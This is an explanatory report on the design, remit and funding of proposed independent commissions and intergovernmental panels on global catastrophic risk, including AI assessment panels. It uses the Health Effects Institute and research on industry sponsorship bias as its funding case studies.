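# Independent commissions on long-term risk: design, funding and influence on policy

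## What a synthesis body is and why long-term risk is said to need one

A synthesis body is an organisation that collects the existing research on a question, works out what researchers agree on and what they still dispute, and reports the result to decision-makers. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies created in 1988. A counterpart for biodiversity followed in 2012, and in June 2025 governments agreed to set up another for chemicals, waste and pollution. Researchers have proposed a similar body for risks that could kill a large part of humanity or bring down civilisation, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts. It could be a permanent panel of governments or a commission, which is a temporary or standing group of named people who study a question and report on it, but have only an advisory role.

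### Synthesis bodies and their neighbours

*Evidence synthesis for policy* (2018), published by the Royal Society and the Academy of Medical Sciences, covers a wide range of methods. A systematic review tries to capture all the relevant evidence and can take many months. In an emergency, experts may have to pool what they know much faster, as a British government advisory group did after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Cochrane, which reviews the evidence behind healthcare decisions, is a familiar example of an organisation that exists to synthesise evidence.

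A synthesis body overlaps with other kinds of organisation. A research institute, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, makes new findings. A think tank develops ideas for policy, as Riesgos Catastróficos Globales does from a Latin American perspective. A regulator holds people to rules, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does by inspecting civil nuclear activities. A campaign group has already reached its conclusion and presses for action on it. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) gives the Union of Concerned Scientists as an example of "scientific activism". One organisation can do more than one of these jobs. Sundaram and Mani work at the Cambridge centre, for example, and their review is a synthesis, which the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council commissioned. A synthesis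 body differs in that such reviews are its main product.

Some writers define the term more narrowly. *Pathways to an Intergovernmental Panel on Pandemics* (Carlson, Trisos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "scientific synthesis body" from panels that give quick advice during an outbreak and from commissions that review past failures. It also expects such a body to build consensus across a large, globally representative set of scientists. *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (Bressler and Alstott, 2023) does not require consensus, and proposes a panel that would report disagreement where it found it. This looser definition seems more useful for long-term risks, because experts disagree so widely about them.

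### Which risks count

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), which Finland's foreign ministry funded, sorts risks by scope (how many people they would affect), severity and probability. An existential risk has the widest scope and the greatest severity. It threatens humanity with premature extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. A catastrophe that left some people alive would also qualify if they could never rebuild society.

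Most authors treat existential risk as a part of global catastrophic risk, but they disagree on how severe an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. Sundaram and Mani trace one early threshold, 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, to a book by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) follows a 2016 report that set the threshold at the death of about 10% of the world's population, or comparable damage. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) adopts the 10% figure but calls it arbitrary, and mentions a rival proposal of 25% together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Bressler and Alstott give no number and ask instead whether civilisation would collapse worldwide.

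The choice matters more than it may seem, as three historical pandemics show.

| Threshold | COVID-19 | 1918 influenza | Black Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses | Yes, on the higher death estimates | Yes | Yes |
| 10% of world population | No | No | Yes |
| 25% of world population, plus disruption of critical systems | No | No | Depends on the estimate |
| Worldwide collapse of civilisation, or extinction | No | No | No |

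Stauffer and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 killed roughly 0.1% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed at most 5.4%, according to Sundaram and Mani. Estimates for the Black Death range from about 13% in Bressler and Alstott to more than half in Sundaram and Mani, which suggests that the historical record is poor. A body with the lowest threshold would have real disasters to study, but one with the highest would have almost none and would have to rely on models and expert judgement.

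Long-term risk, the broadest of the terms, covers any risk whose main harm may come decades from now or fall on people not yet born, so it includes both of the other categories. The event that causes the harm may still happen soon. Stauffer and colleagues call it a misconception that catastrophic risks lie only in the far future, and point out that the threat of nuclear war has been present for over 75 years.

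### The argument from under-provision

The case for a new body usually starts with politicians' time horizons. A government that faces an election within a few years pays for prevention now, while any benefit may arrive under its successors, and voters may never notice it. Jones and colleagues call the result "presentism", which they assume rather than try to prove. They contrast this with Singapore, where one party has governed for half a century and the state has valued scenario planning since the 1980s. But Singapore is also small, young and short of natural resources, and they think a sense of national insecurity encourages planning too. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference comes from elections.

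Next comes an argument from economics. Reducing a worldwide risk is a global public good: every country enjoys the benefit, whether or not it helped to pay. Suppose a measure costs *c* and brings the world an expected benefit *B*. The world gains whenever *B* is larger than *c*. A single government, however, may count only the share *s* of the benefit that falls within its borders, and of that only the fraction *g* that goes to people now alive. It will then act alone only if

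*s* × *g* × *B* > *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure would cost a country $10 billion and be worth $1,000 billion to the world. The country would receive 2% of that benefit, and a quarter of its share would go to people alive today. A government that counts only the benefit to its living citizens would value the measure at $5 billion and decline, although it is worth a hundred times its cost. Each government has the same reason to wait for the others. People not yet born would gain most, but they have no vote.

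The Global Priorities Project adds that people are bad at judging *B*. They tend to discount disasters they cannot recall, and nobody can recall an existential one. They also respond weakly to scale. In a 1992 study, researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the answers were $80, $78 and $88.

None of this makes inaction inevitable. The Global Priorities Project cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances that came into force in 1989. Nearly all states ratified it and resisted the temptation to free ride, even though it had no central enforcement body and many of its benefits will go to later generations. The Project also warns that many existential risks may be much harder to deal with.

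The argument explains why the world invests too little in prevention, but not how a synthesis body would help. A report doesn't change *s* or *g*, so governments would still have an incentive to free-ride even if they were well informed. A synthesis body could correct governments' estimates of *B* and *c* and give them a common set of facts to negotiate from, but this would matter only if those facts are currently hard to obtain.

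### Scattered research

The evidence on this point is fairly good. Bressler and Alstott list more than ten fields with relevant work, from geology to psychology, and note that most of it is part of each field's ordinary research and was not done with global catastrophe in mind, so someone searching for that subject by name would miss it. Sundaram and Mani found only 455 documents up to 2024 under "existential risk" in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and 131 under "global catastrophic risk". They add that much of what specialists write circulates as informal reports, shared online documents and forum posts, which a standard systematic search would not pick up. The authorship is also narrow, with 64.8% of the recent literature coming from the United States and Britain and 1.1% from Africa.

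Academic career incentives make the problem worse. The Royal Society observes that a single study, or even a single discipline, rarely answers a policy question, yet British research funding and assessment mainly reward original work. Researchers therefore have reason to leave synthesis to others, and too little of it is done, much as too little is done to reduce risk.

Responsibility is just as scattered. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Kemp and Rhodes's review of the relevant international law, found that memberships and mandates were fragmented both within and across hazards. Treaties cover nuclear weapons and climate change, usually inadequately in their view, while solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight) is largely or completely ungoverned. An official who wanted to compare the danger from volcanoes with that from engineered viruses would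 have no obvious office to consult.

### Are reports the bottleneck?

The record of past pandemic reviews is a problem for anyone who wants another panel. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up the review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response at its members' request. The panel's *COVID-19* (2021) counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since the influenza pandemic of 2009. They had issued 16 reports, but governments and agencies never carried out most of the recommendations. Contradictory advice does not explain this, because the panel's earlier *Second report on progress* (2021) had compared 12 such bodies and found that they consistently asked for a stronger WHO. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, the panel's co-chair and a former president of Liberia, complained that storerooms were "full of reports and reviews of previous health crises", in remarks carried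 by the Florida public broadcaster WUSF (2021).

The panel itself thought the problem was political, because nobody had assembled a coalition with enough power to push the reforms through. After the Ebola epidemic in west Africa, for example, a UN panel recommended a high-level council on public health crises. According to *Resetting international systems for pandemic preparedness and response*, the proposal failed because of a perception that a council would weaken WHO. A monitoring board was set up instead in 2018, with members appointed by the heads of WHO and the World Bank. Better virology would probably not have changed that outcome.

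Still, the record does not rule out the idea. Most of those panels were small, and many convened after an outbreak to review the response to it. Carlson and colleagues conjecture that an intergovernmental panel might have more success in influencing governments, because governments would take part in its work. There was also a gap in knowledge. The Independent Panel found that the main scores of national preparedness had failed to predict how well countries coped with COVID-19. The United States came top of one index. The scores took too little account of political leadership and trust in government. The world had therefore both ignored its advisers and measured the wrong things. Only cases in which expert advice did or did not influence a government can show which failure matters more.

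### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) sets out the usual terms for judging such cases. Advice is credible when its audience finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient when it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time. It is legitimate when the audience thinks the process was fair and took its values and interests into account. All three depend on who is judging, so a state official may trust a groundwater survey that local landowners dismiss.

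Cash and colleagues argue that advice must meet a minimum standard on all three qualities at once. The Global Biodiversity Assessment fell short on salience because it dealt with questions that held little interest for the governments it was meant for, and they largely ignored it. But efforts to raise one quality can lower another. The founders of the IPCC put credibility first, with peer review and strict vetting of participants. The vetting reassured some people but made the process look unfair to participants from developing countries, who soon began to question how few of the scientists and perspectives came from poorer countries.

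The qualities can also increase together. In southwest Nebraska, a water district and a county adviser brought farmers and scientists together to model a shrinking aquifer. The farmers and state managers chose the questions, and the scientists kept using peer review. Several Texas districts without such go-betweens were ready to regulate pumping but lacked the information to convince their constituents.

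This framework rests on a literature review, workshops and case studies in four areas, and by its own account it offers no formula for striking the balance. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, a study based on over seventy interviews about urban water, argues that the three criteria mainly reflect scientists' perspective and proposes applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. Applicability and timing are close to salience, but nothing on the list obviously corresponds to legitimacy.

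A body on catastrophic risk has a further handicap, because nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction against the outcome. Cash and colleagues note that credibility can grow as users check whether the scientists got it right, as a farmer can with a drought forecast. Without that check, audiences will have to go by what Cash and colleagues call proxies: who took part, how they worked and which organisations stood behind them.

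Much therefore depends on how the founders set up the body. They have to choose its tasks, including whether it covers one hazard or all of them and whether it may recommend policies. Its funding must not give any government, company or foundation influence over the findings, or appear to. In choosing members, the founders have to balance the need for established specialists, who are mostly British and American, against the need for a panel that the rest of the world would accept as representative. They also have to decide how the body handles disagreement and whether governments approve the text. Carlson and colleagues observe that government approval gives a report weight in negotiations but sometimes weakens its language. The body can limit its outreach to explaining its findings or also campaign, at some risk to its credibility. Its powers can vary widely too. Among the institutions for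 future generations that Jones and colleagues studied, some could only research and advise, while Israel's could initiate and veto legislation.

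## What the proposed commissions would do and how wide their remit would be

People who want a synthesis body for catastrophic risks disagree about what it should do. Some want a UN panel that covers every such risk and recommends policies. Others would accept a national office, or a panel that establishes the facts about a single technology. A few commissions have already operated, so the proposals can be compared with their short record.

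### A UN panel for all global catastrophes

Bressler and Alstott have drawn up the most detailed plan, for an International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks. The UN General Assembly could create the panel by resolution, as one of its subsidiary organs. They compare the panel to someone who surveys a forest and advises on precautions but leaves the firefighting to others.

They sketch two working groups as an illustration. One would report on particular dangers: nuclear weapons, pandemics, artificial intelligence (AI), climate change, biodiversity loss, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The other would cover subjects relevant to all of these, such as forecasting methods, how failures spread through complex systems, and how much weight cost-benefit analysis gives to future people. Reports on particular dangers would share one outline, covering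 causes, direct and indirect effects, timing, likelihood and options for prevention. A report on climate change, for instance, would assess whether warming could itself bring down civilisation and how it would affect the chance and severity of other catastrophes.

Each report would go through five stages:

1. The board of a working group proposes a topic. Every participating country has one delegate, and the delegates have a month to vote. Work starts if 90% of those who vote agree.
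2. The board picks two team leaders, one from a developing economy and one from a developed one. For a report on a particular danger, one must be a natural scientist or technical expert and the other a social scientist. They recruit volunteer authors, and each working group has five to ten paid staff to help.
3. The authors draft their findings in about a year. Outside experts then criticise the draft, and the panel publishes their comments without saying who made which.
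4. The authors revise the text, and the team leaders write a technical summary and a summary for policymakers, which contains the recommendations. Delegates have two months to comment. They also vote on each recommendation, and the authors learn the tallies.
5. Delegates vote on the final version. The findings need 90% endorsement as a whole, the technical summary needs it section by section, and the summary for policymakers needs it line by line.

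All this would probably take most of two years. Reports would appear when ready during a five-year cycle. At the end of the cycle, each working group would combine its reports into one summary, and the delegates would then reconsider the whole plan, including which working groups should exist. The IPCC, by contrast, builds each cycle of five to seven years around one very large assessment.

The recommendations are the boldest part of the design, because the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, try to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Carlson and colleagues note that neither can recommend specific actions to specific governments, and they suspect that states might refuse to create a body on pandemics with the power to challenge their decisions. Bressler and Alstott would address this by giving states a vote on every line. That may make the panel easier to accept, but a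 recommendation that nine in ten governments will endorse is unlikely to require much of them. If published, the tallies from the fourth stage could be more informative than the final text, because they would show which measures had wide support and which had almost none. But the plan provides only for sending them to the authors.

### National versions

Jones and colleagues propose something much lighter for Britain. Organisations that already study extreme risks or the long-term future, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Oxford Martin School, would form an expert panel with a mandate to influence policy. The government would need to do little except listen. It could later turn the panel into a public body at arm's length from ministers, like the existing Committee on Radioactive Waste Management. Jones and colleagues chose modest proposals because stronger institutions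 for future generations had not lasted. One weakness is that the panel would consist of organisations whose field would benefit if ministers took these risks more seriously.

They are firmer about remit, arguing that any institution for future generations should have an explicit duty to consider existential risks from new technology as well as environmental sustainability. Of the six institutions they studied, only Israel's came close to having such a duty, through a note to its founding law that mentioned genetic engineering and other technological developments.

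In *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) propose that New Zealand create a Parliamentary Commissioner for Extreme Risks, an independent officer who would work with a committee of MPs. They say any such office must be anticipatory, central, coordinating, apolitical, transparent, adaptive and accountable. Before Covid-19, the country had planned for pandemic influenza but not for a coronavirus, and its decision-makers had not considered the border closure and managed quarantine they came to rely on. The government also keeps its national risk register secret.

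The commissioner's office would rank risks, publish reports that look 50 years or more ahead, bring in outsiders to find weaknesses in existing plans, and press for international cooperation. It would also oversee the measures meant to reduce the risks. This duty fits poorly with the others, because the commissioner would be assessing results for which the office was partly responsible.

Boyd and Wilson compared eight possible structures, including a ministry, a commission and a larger role for the auditor-general. They marked the commission down as too far from the centre of government and possibly short on accountability. The commissioner did better, but the comparison was not quite fair, because no such office existed. They credited it with features it "could satisfy" by design, while they judged several of the alternatives on their record. They concede that other structures could work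 if designed with the seven features in mind. They also concede that a government could ignore a commissioner, as New Zealand's government sometimes seems to ignore its commissioner for the environment.

Their case for openness is sound but has limits. Britain publishes a version of its risk register, and Boyd and Wilson point out in a briefing for the Public Health Communication Centre that the 2017 edition put expected deaths from an emerging infectious disease at no more than 100. Publication let outsiders object but did not prevent the mistake.

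### Panels on advanced AI

Two proposals from 2023 apply the IPCC model to AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, meaning AI at the edge of what is technically possible. The commission would assess benefits as well as dangers, including what AI could do for poorer countries and how regulation affects innovation. But there was little research for it to synthesise. For comparison, the paper cites a recent IPCC assessment for which 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. An AI commission would first have to encourage research by holding conferences, publishing research agendas and perhaps writing a common conceptual framework, as IPBES did.

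Ho and colleagues think the aim of their proposed commission is worthwhile in most circumstances, but they doubt that a commission with broad political representation could reach a meaningful consensus. They suggest that less formal panels might keep up better with the technology.

The International Panel on AI Safety would have a narrower remit. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, limit it to safety and security and give it no power to regulate or make policy. It would begin purely as a fact-finding exercise, regularly estimating what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and when they might reach particular milestones. The proposal's seven authors included Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) explained the narrow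 remit in a newspaper article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, arguing that a panel can avoid conflicts of interest if it stays out of primary research and policy proposals.

The plan may not keep to this. The panel would help to produce measures of AI progress where no agreed ones exist, and it would develop international benchmarks. Designing tests for companies' products is a more active role than summarising the literature. Suleyman and colleagues also want the panel to protect companies' intellectual property so that companies will share detailed information with it. The panel might then hold information it could not publish, and outsiders would have to take some of its findings on trust. The proposal calls for stable funding but does not specify the source.

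Governments did take up the general idea. As Pouget, Dennis and colleagues recount in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Britain led 28 countries and the European Union in launching an international scientific report on AI safety, and the United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI. However, a body modelled on the IPCC may face some of the same opponents. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in the United States, dismissed the IPCC's own assessments as "supposedly authoritative" in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*.

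### What commissions have produced

Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations. Its 19 members were public figures, including Michelle Bachelet of Chile and Trevor Manuel of South Africa. After a year's work it published *Now for the Long Term* (2013), which covered tax avoidance, official statistics and chronic disease as well as catastrophes. Its proposals included an early-warning platform for threats to cybersecurity and expiry dates for publicly funded international organisations.

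Twelve months later, in *Taking action now, for the long term* (2014), the Oxford Martin School counted well over a million online visits to the report and 34 events about it. The school was pursuing four recommendations, all still at the stage of talks. A working group was writing a proposal for a global statistics watchdog. The school was approaching countries that might join companies and cities in a climate coalition. It was also discussing with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, what an index of long-term government should measure. A plan for a network of cities against chronic disease had led to meetings with officials in London. A year is not long for such work, but the school was describing its own project and had every reason to mention more concrete progress.

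*Looking Past the Inbox* (2013), a review from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, praised the commission's ideas but criticised it for asking elected leaders to put long-term global interests ahead of their voters' immediate ones without saying what incentive they would have to do so. The review also faulted the commission for assuming that governments fail to cooperate mainly because they lack knowledge, when their interests often conflict. Much the same criticism applies to the pandemic panels whose recommendations governments did not act on.

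Australia's Commission for the Human Future worked faster and more loosely. This group of researchers and public figures, chaired by John Hewson of the Australian National University, issued a communiqué dated 28 March 2020 and a round-table report in April. *Ten 'catastrophic' threats to our survival* lists ecological collapse, scarce resources, nuclear arms, climate change, global poisoning, failure of the food system, pandemics, uncontrolled technologies, overpopulation, and "denial and delusion". The commission called on all nations to prepare a plan for survival and, in a passage printed by The New Daily (2020), claimed that no government had a plan for dealing with these risks as one system. But it did not rank them, as an article in The Conversation noted. The result reads more like an appeal than a synthesis, and a finance minister could agree with all of it without knowing what to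 pay for first. The list also includes a state of mind alongside physical hazards, which makes ranking even harder.

The UN's Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War has a much narrower remit. The General Assembly created it in December 2024, on a proposal from Ireland and New Zealand. According to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, while China voted in favour and the United States abstained. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office, describes 21 experts who serve in a personal capacity and cover seven fields, from atmospheric science to agriculture and public health. They are to assess the physical and social effects of a nuclear war over days, weeks and decades, and to identify where more research is needed. They were still consulting interested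 groups in April 2026, and their report is due in 2027.

That report will fill a gap, since the last UN study of this breadth dates from 1988. Because the panel is temporary, its findings may go just as long without an update. The mandate also covers the consequences of a nuclear war but not its probability, so a government could not use the report alone to compare the risk of nuclear war with that of a pandemic. Neutrality may also be a problem. Tomonaga, the deputy chair and a survivor of the atomic bombings, told reporters that a world without nuclear weapons was impossible unless states abandoned nuclear deterrence, according to The Nation (Thailand). The experts are not asked to settle that question.

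### One body for all risks, or one for each

Comparison is the best reason for a broad remit. Boyd and Wilson observe that every government department thinks its own risks are important, so somebody has to look at the whole set. They would rank risks by the harm that action could avoid in an average year. Suppose that a catastrophe has a yearly probability *p* and would kill *L* people, and that some measure would remove a fraction *a* of the risk. The measure then saves *p* × *L* × *a* lives a year on average. With invented numbers for two risks:

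| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Average deaths per year | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of the risk that the measure removes | 1% | 50% |
| Average deaths avoided per year | 1,000 | 5,000 |

If both measures cost the same, the money should go to risk B, even though risk A kills ten times as many people on average. Two separate panels would probably miss this, especially if one counted deaths and the other economic losses. But if the true chance of risk B were one in a million, the measure against it would save only 500 lives a year and the ranking would reverse. An error of that size is quite possible for unprecedented events.

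A broad remit also helps with risks that interact or lead to the same emergency. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, warns in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* that even a limited nuclear exchange could set off failures in food, water, energy and trade far from the explosions. Nuclear war, a supervolcano or an asteroid could each darken the sky and ruin harvests, so Boyd and Wilson suggest planning for the loss of sunlight whatever the cause. But studying interactions does not strictly require a single body. The IPCC and IPBES have held a joint workshop on climate and biodiversity, and IPBES has held one on pandemics. Carlson and colleagues say that such workshops produce reports faster than full assessments do, although governments do not endorse the results and may pay less attention to them.

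Specialised bodies can study a risk in more depth. For pandemics alone, Carlson and colleagues list open questions about which pathogens are most dangerous, how farming and the wildlife trade contribute, the downsides of lockdowns and how to counter misinformation. Bressler and Alstott sketch a working group that would handle all this as well as supervolcanoes and six other dangers. Subjects also change at different speeds, so a report on asteroids may stay useful for many years while one on AI could be out of date before delegates vote on it.

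A specialised body is also more likely to have a ready user for its reports. The IPCC serves the UN climate convention and IPBES the Convention on Biological Diversity, and countries use their reports as evidence when they negotiate. No such treaty covers global catastrophic risk as a whole. The case for a broad remit is stronger for a national office than for an international panel, because a national commissioner would report to a parliament that can legislate on any of the risks.

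Judging by the bodies they have created, governments seem to have reached a similar view. Climate change, biodiversity, chemicals, nuclear war and AI each have a panel or an agreement to set one up, and UN agencies had planned another on antimicrobial resistance for 2025. The broader Global Catastrophic Risks Report comes from a Swedish non-profit, the Global Challenges Foundation, according to the Earth Commission, a scientific group that the foundation helps to fund. A new body with a broad remit would do best to take the science of each hazard from the specialised panels where they exist. It could then concentrate on comparing risks, the links between them and hazards that no panel covers, such as supervolcanoes.

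### An illustrative commission

A hypothetical commission on global catastrophic risk can illustrate the remaining choices. Suppose it has $10 million a year, with a third each from governments, companies and foundations. Its tasks are to synthesize research, educate officials and the public, and advocate for policies that would reduce the risks.

The budget is respectable by the standards of the field. Carlson and colleagues put the operating costs of the IPCC and IPBES at about $7 million a year each, although both depend on unpaid authors. But the budget would still be small for a broad remit. If the commission spent everything on synthesis and divided it equally among the eight dangers on Bressler and Alstott's list, each would get $1.25 million a year, less than a fifth of what the IPCC spends on climate change alone. The same budget would also have to cover education and advocacy.

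## Combining government, corporate and philanthropic money

A commission funded in equal parts by governments, companies and foundations has to keep all three from shaping its findings and carry on if one of them stops funding it. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American non-profit organisation that studies air pollution, has long experience of both problems. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry have funded it jointly since 1980.

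### The Health Effects Institute

HEI grew out of a dispute between vehicle makers and EPA over exhaust fumes. From 1977 the Clean Air Act required the companies to test how their emissions affected health, but they were on bad terms with EPA, and each side used research to defend its own position. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, Greenbaum (2022) recalled how EPA's administrator and the companies' chief executives looked for a better way to produce science that both could trust. Greenbaum was HEI's president, so this is the founders' version of events. His account suggests that the companies agreed to pay partly because the law already required them to do some kind of research. A commission on catastrophic risk would be asking most companies for money that they have no duty to spend.

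EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must both agree to the members of HEI's board, so either side can keep out someone it considers the other's ally. The board then appoints HEI's scientific committees without needing the sponsors' approval. Giving each side a veto suits two opposing sponsors who want an impartial body, but with three kinds of funder, and several of each, the same rule could easily leave board seats empty.

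Sponsors can influence which subjects HEI studies, but not which studies it funds. Sponsors, scientists and other interested groups help shape a five-year plan, and a Research Committee then issues calls for proposals. Under HEI's *Conflict of Interest Policies*, sponsors may comment on a draft call but may not apply for the money or take part in the decision. Outside experts assess the applications, the committee picks the best, and the board gives final approval after checking how the committee chose.

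A separate Review Committee judges the results. According to *HEI's Research and Review Processes*, its members play no part in selecting or supervising studies, and the Research Committee's involvement ends when the investigators submit their final report.

HEI then publishes the results of every study, whether or not they suit a sponsor, with the Review Committee's commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses. Investigators can also publish in journals, but they must report every analysis they ran to HEI, which has access to the underlying data. This makes it hard for anyone to hide an unwelcome finding or report only the most favourable analysis. HEI also takes no position on policy, which gives sponsors one less reason to fight over its conclusions.

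Most of these rules govern new research. HEI's Special Reports, which review existing studies, are the part of its work that most resembles that of a synthesis body. Panels appointed by the board write them and outside experts review them, according to *HEI's Processes for Special Reports*. The rules for these reports are looser, because HEI may ask people associated with its sponsors to act as external reviewers if they have unique expertise. That is reasonable when, for example, the only expert on a new engine works for its manufacturer. A commission that produced only such reviews would need a stricter rule, or would at least have to publish the sponsors' comments.

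The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has published findings that its industry sponsors probably did not welcome. Its 2025 annual report describes a dispute over two studies that linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates. The studies had formed the scientific basis for new American air standards in 1997, and lawmakers and industry groups questioned whether they were reliable. HEI arranged an independent reanalysis, which confirmed the original findings in 2000. In 2010, an HEI review found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes asthma worse in children, and carmakers continued to fund the institute. However, these are HEI's own examples, and they don't show whether sponsors steered its five-year plans away from other awkward subjects.

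The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, assessed HEI in its early years. In *Air Quality Standards* (1986), it counted 49 HEI projects with an estimated cost of $15 million. EPA and industry officials both considered HEI's work credible and objective. EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to policy at the time, and GAO suggested that more open dialogue between EPA and HEI could increase the number of relevant projects. GAO found no reason to stop the funding.

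GAO also reported that EPA got $2 of research for each federal dollar, but that follows from splitting the cost with industry and has little to do with how well HEI worked. HEI had completed only four of the projects at the time, so there was little finished research to assess. The officials' praise is more informative than sponsors' praise usually is, because the two sides had been at odds and HEI's purpose was to produce results that both would accept.

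### The institute's finances today

The balance between the two main sponsors has become less even, as HEI's accounts show.

| Year to 30 June, $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | 4.30 | 2.22 |
| Industry contributions | 5.27 | 5.25 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.38 | 5.14 |
| Other income | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| **Total income** | **12.97** | **13.25** |
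| Expenses | 15.15 | 15.74 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 8.37 | 5.88 |

EPA gave more in total in 2025 than in 2024, but the increase was all for energy research. Its grants for HEI's original programme fell by almost half, and industry's share of the combined total of those grants and industry contributions rose from 55% to 70%. HEI's *HEI Sponsors* page describes the funding from EPA and the vehicle industry as "typically" balanced, but it was not in 2025. Timing may explain part of the drop, because EPA's next grant did not begin until September 2025. That grant is worth $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, a website that carries federal award records. This averages $3 million a year, which is more than in 2025 but well below 2024.

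EPA's budget is also uncertain. E&E News' *'Practical stewardship'* reports that, for the 2027 financial year, the White House proposed cutting it by more than half and House Republicans by 20%. After a similar House proposal the year before, Congress cut it by only 4%. If the larger cuts went through, HEI would have little time to adjust. It spent more than it received in both 2024 and 2025, and donors had restricted the use of almost two-thirds of its remaining net assets. The unrestricted part, about $2.1 million, would cover roughly seven weeks of spending.

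### Do funders sway findings?

HEI's rules are needed only if funding affects research results, and the best evidence that it does comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review published in 2017, covers 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and device companies with studies that had other sponsors. The companies' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors had favourable results, we would expect about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies to have them too. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

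Standard checks for bias did not explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most measures of sound method, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Companies may also prefer to pay for trials they expect to succeed, which involves no misconduct but still makes the published record look more favorable than it should. A commission that screened studies only for technical quality would miss much of this.

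Mixed funding may reduce bias towards the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 highly cited trials. The conclusions favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the 303 trials that companies funded alone, and in 80% of the 106 that companies funded together with others. Other differences between the trials may explain part of this gap. Covid-19 trials, for example, produced fewer favourable results and relied less often on companies alone. Successful trials also attract more citations, which would raise both percentages. Still, 80% is high, which suggests that adding public money does not by itself make research neutral.

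The same trials show why HEI insists on access to data, which readers need to check a study's findings. A full protocol was available for 92% of the 303 trials funded by companies alone, against 72% of the other 297. But outsiders could get the data from only one of the company trials, compared with 15 of the others.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how companies can influence research without anyone falsifying a result. Suppose honest researchers use a variety of methods, some of which tend to find less harm. A company can fund the researchers who use those methods and otherwise leave them alone. They will then publish more and win more promotions, and their methods will spread. A company can also pay for good research on a different cause of the same problem, as Coca-Cola did when it funded extensive work on the link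 between obesity and lack of exercise.

Standards of proof can also vary in ways that suit a company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare how Meta, the owner of Facebook, and its research partners treated statistical significance in different studies. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a p-value below 0.1. A collaboration on the 2020 US election found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised this to 0.076, so the researchers called the effect not significant, although it would have passed the test in the well-being study. Such corrections are good practice, but applying them to harms and not to benefits creates an imbalance, which a synthesis would repeat if it copied each study's conclusions.

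These ties are common, and readers often cannot see them. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 articles in leading journals for *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026). In 49% of them, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20% of the articles. Ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This pattern would be expected if companies preferred research that blamed users, but the study cannot establish that they caused it. The study's definition of a tie is broad and includes co-writing a paper with a company employee. However, public records captured only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the journals' academic editors, so the true figures could well be higher.

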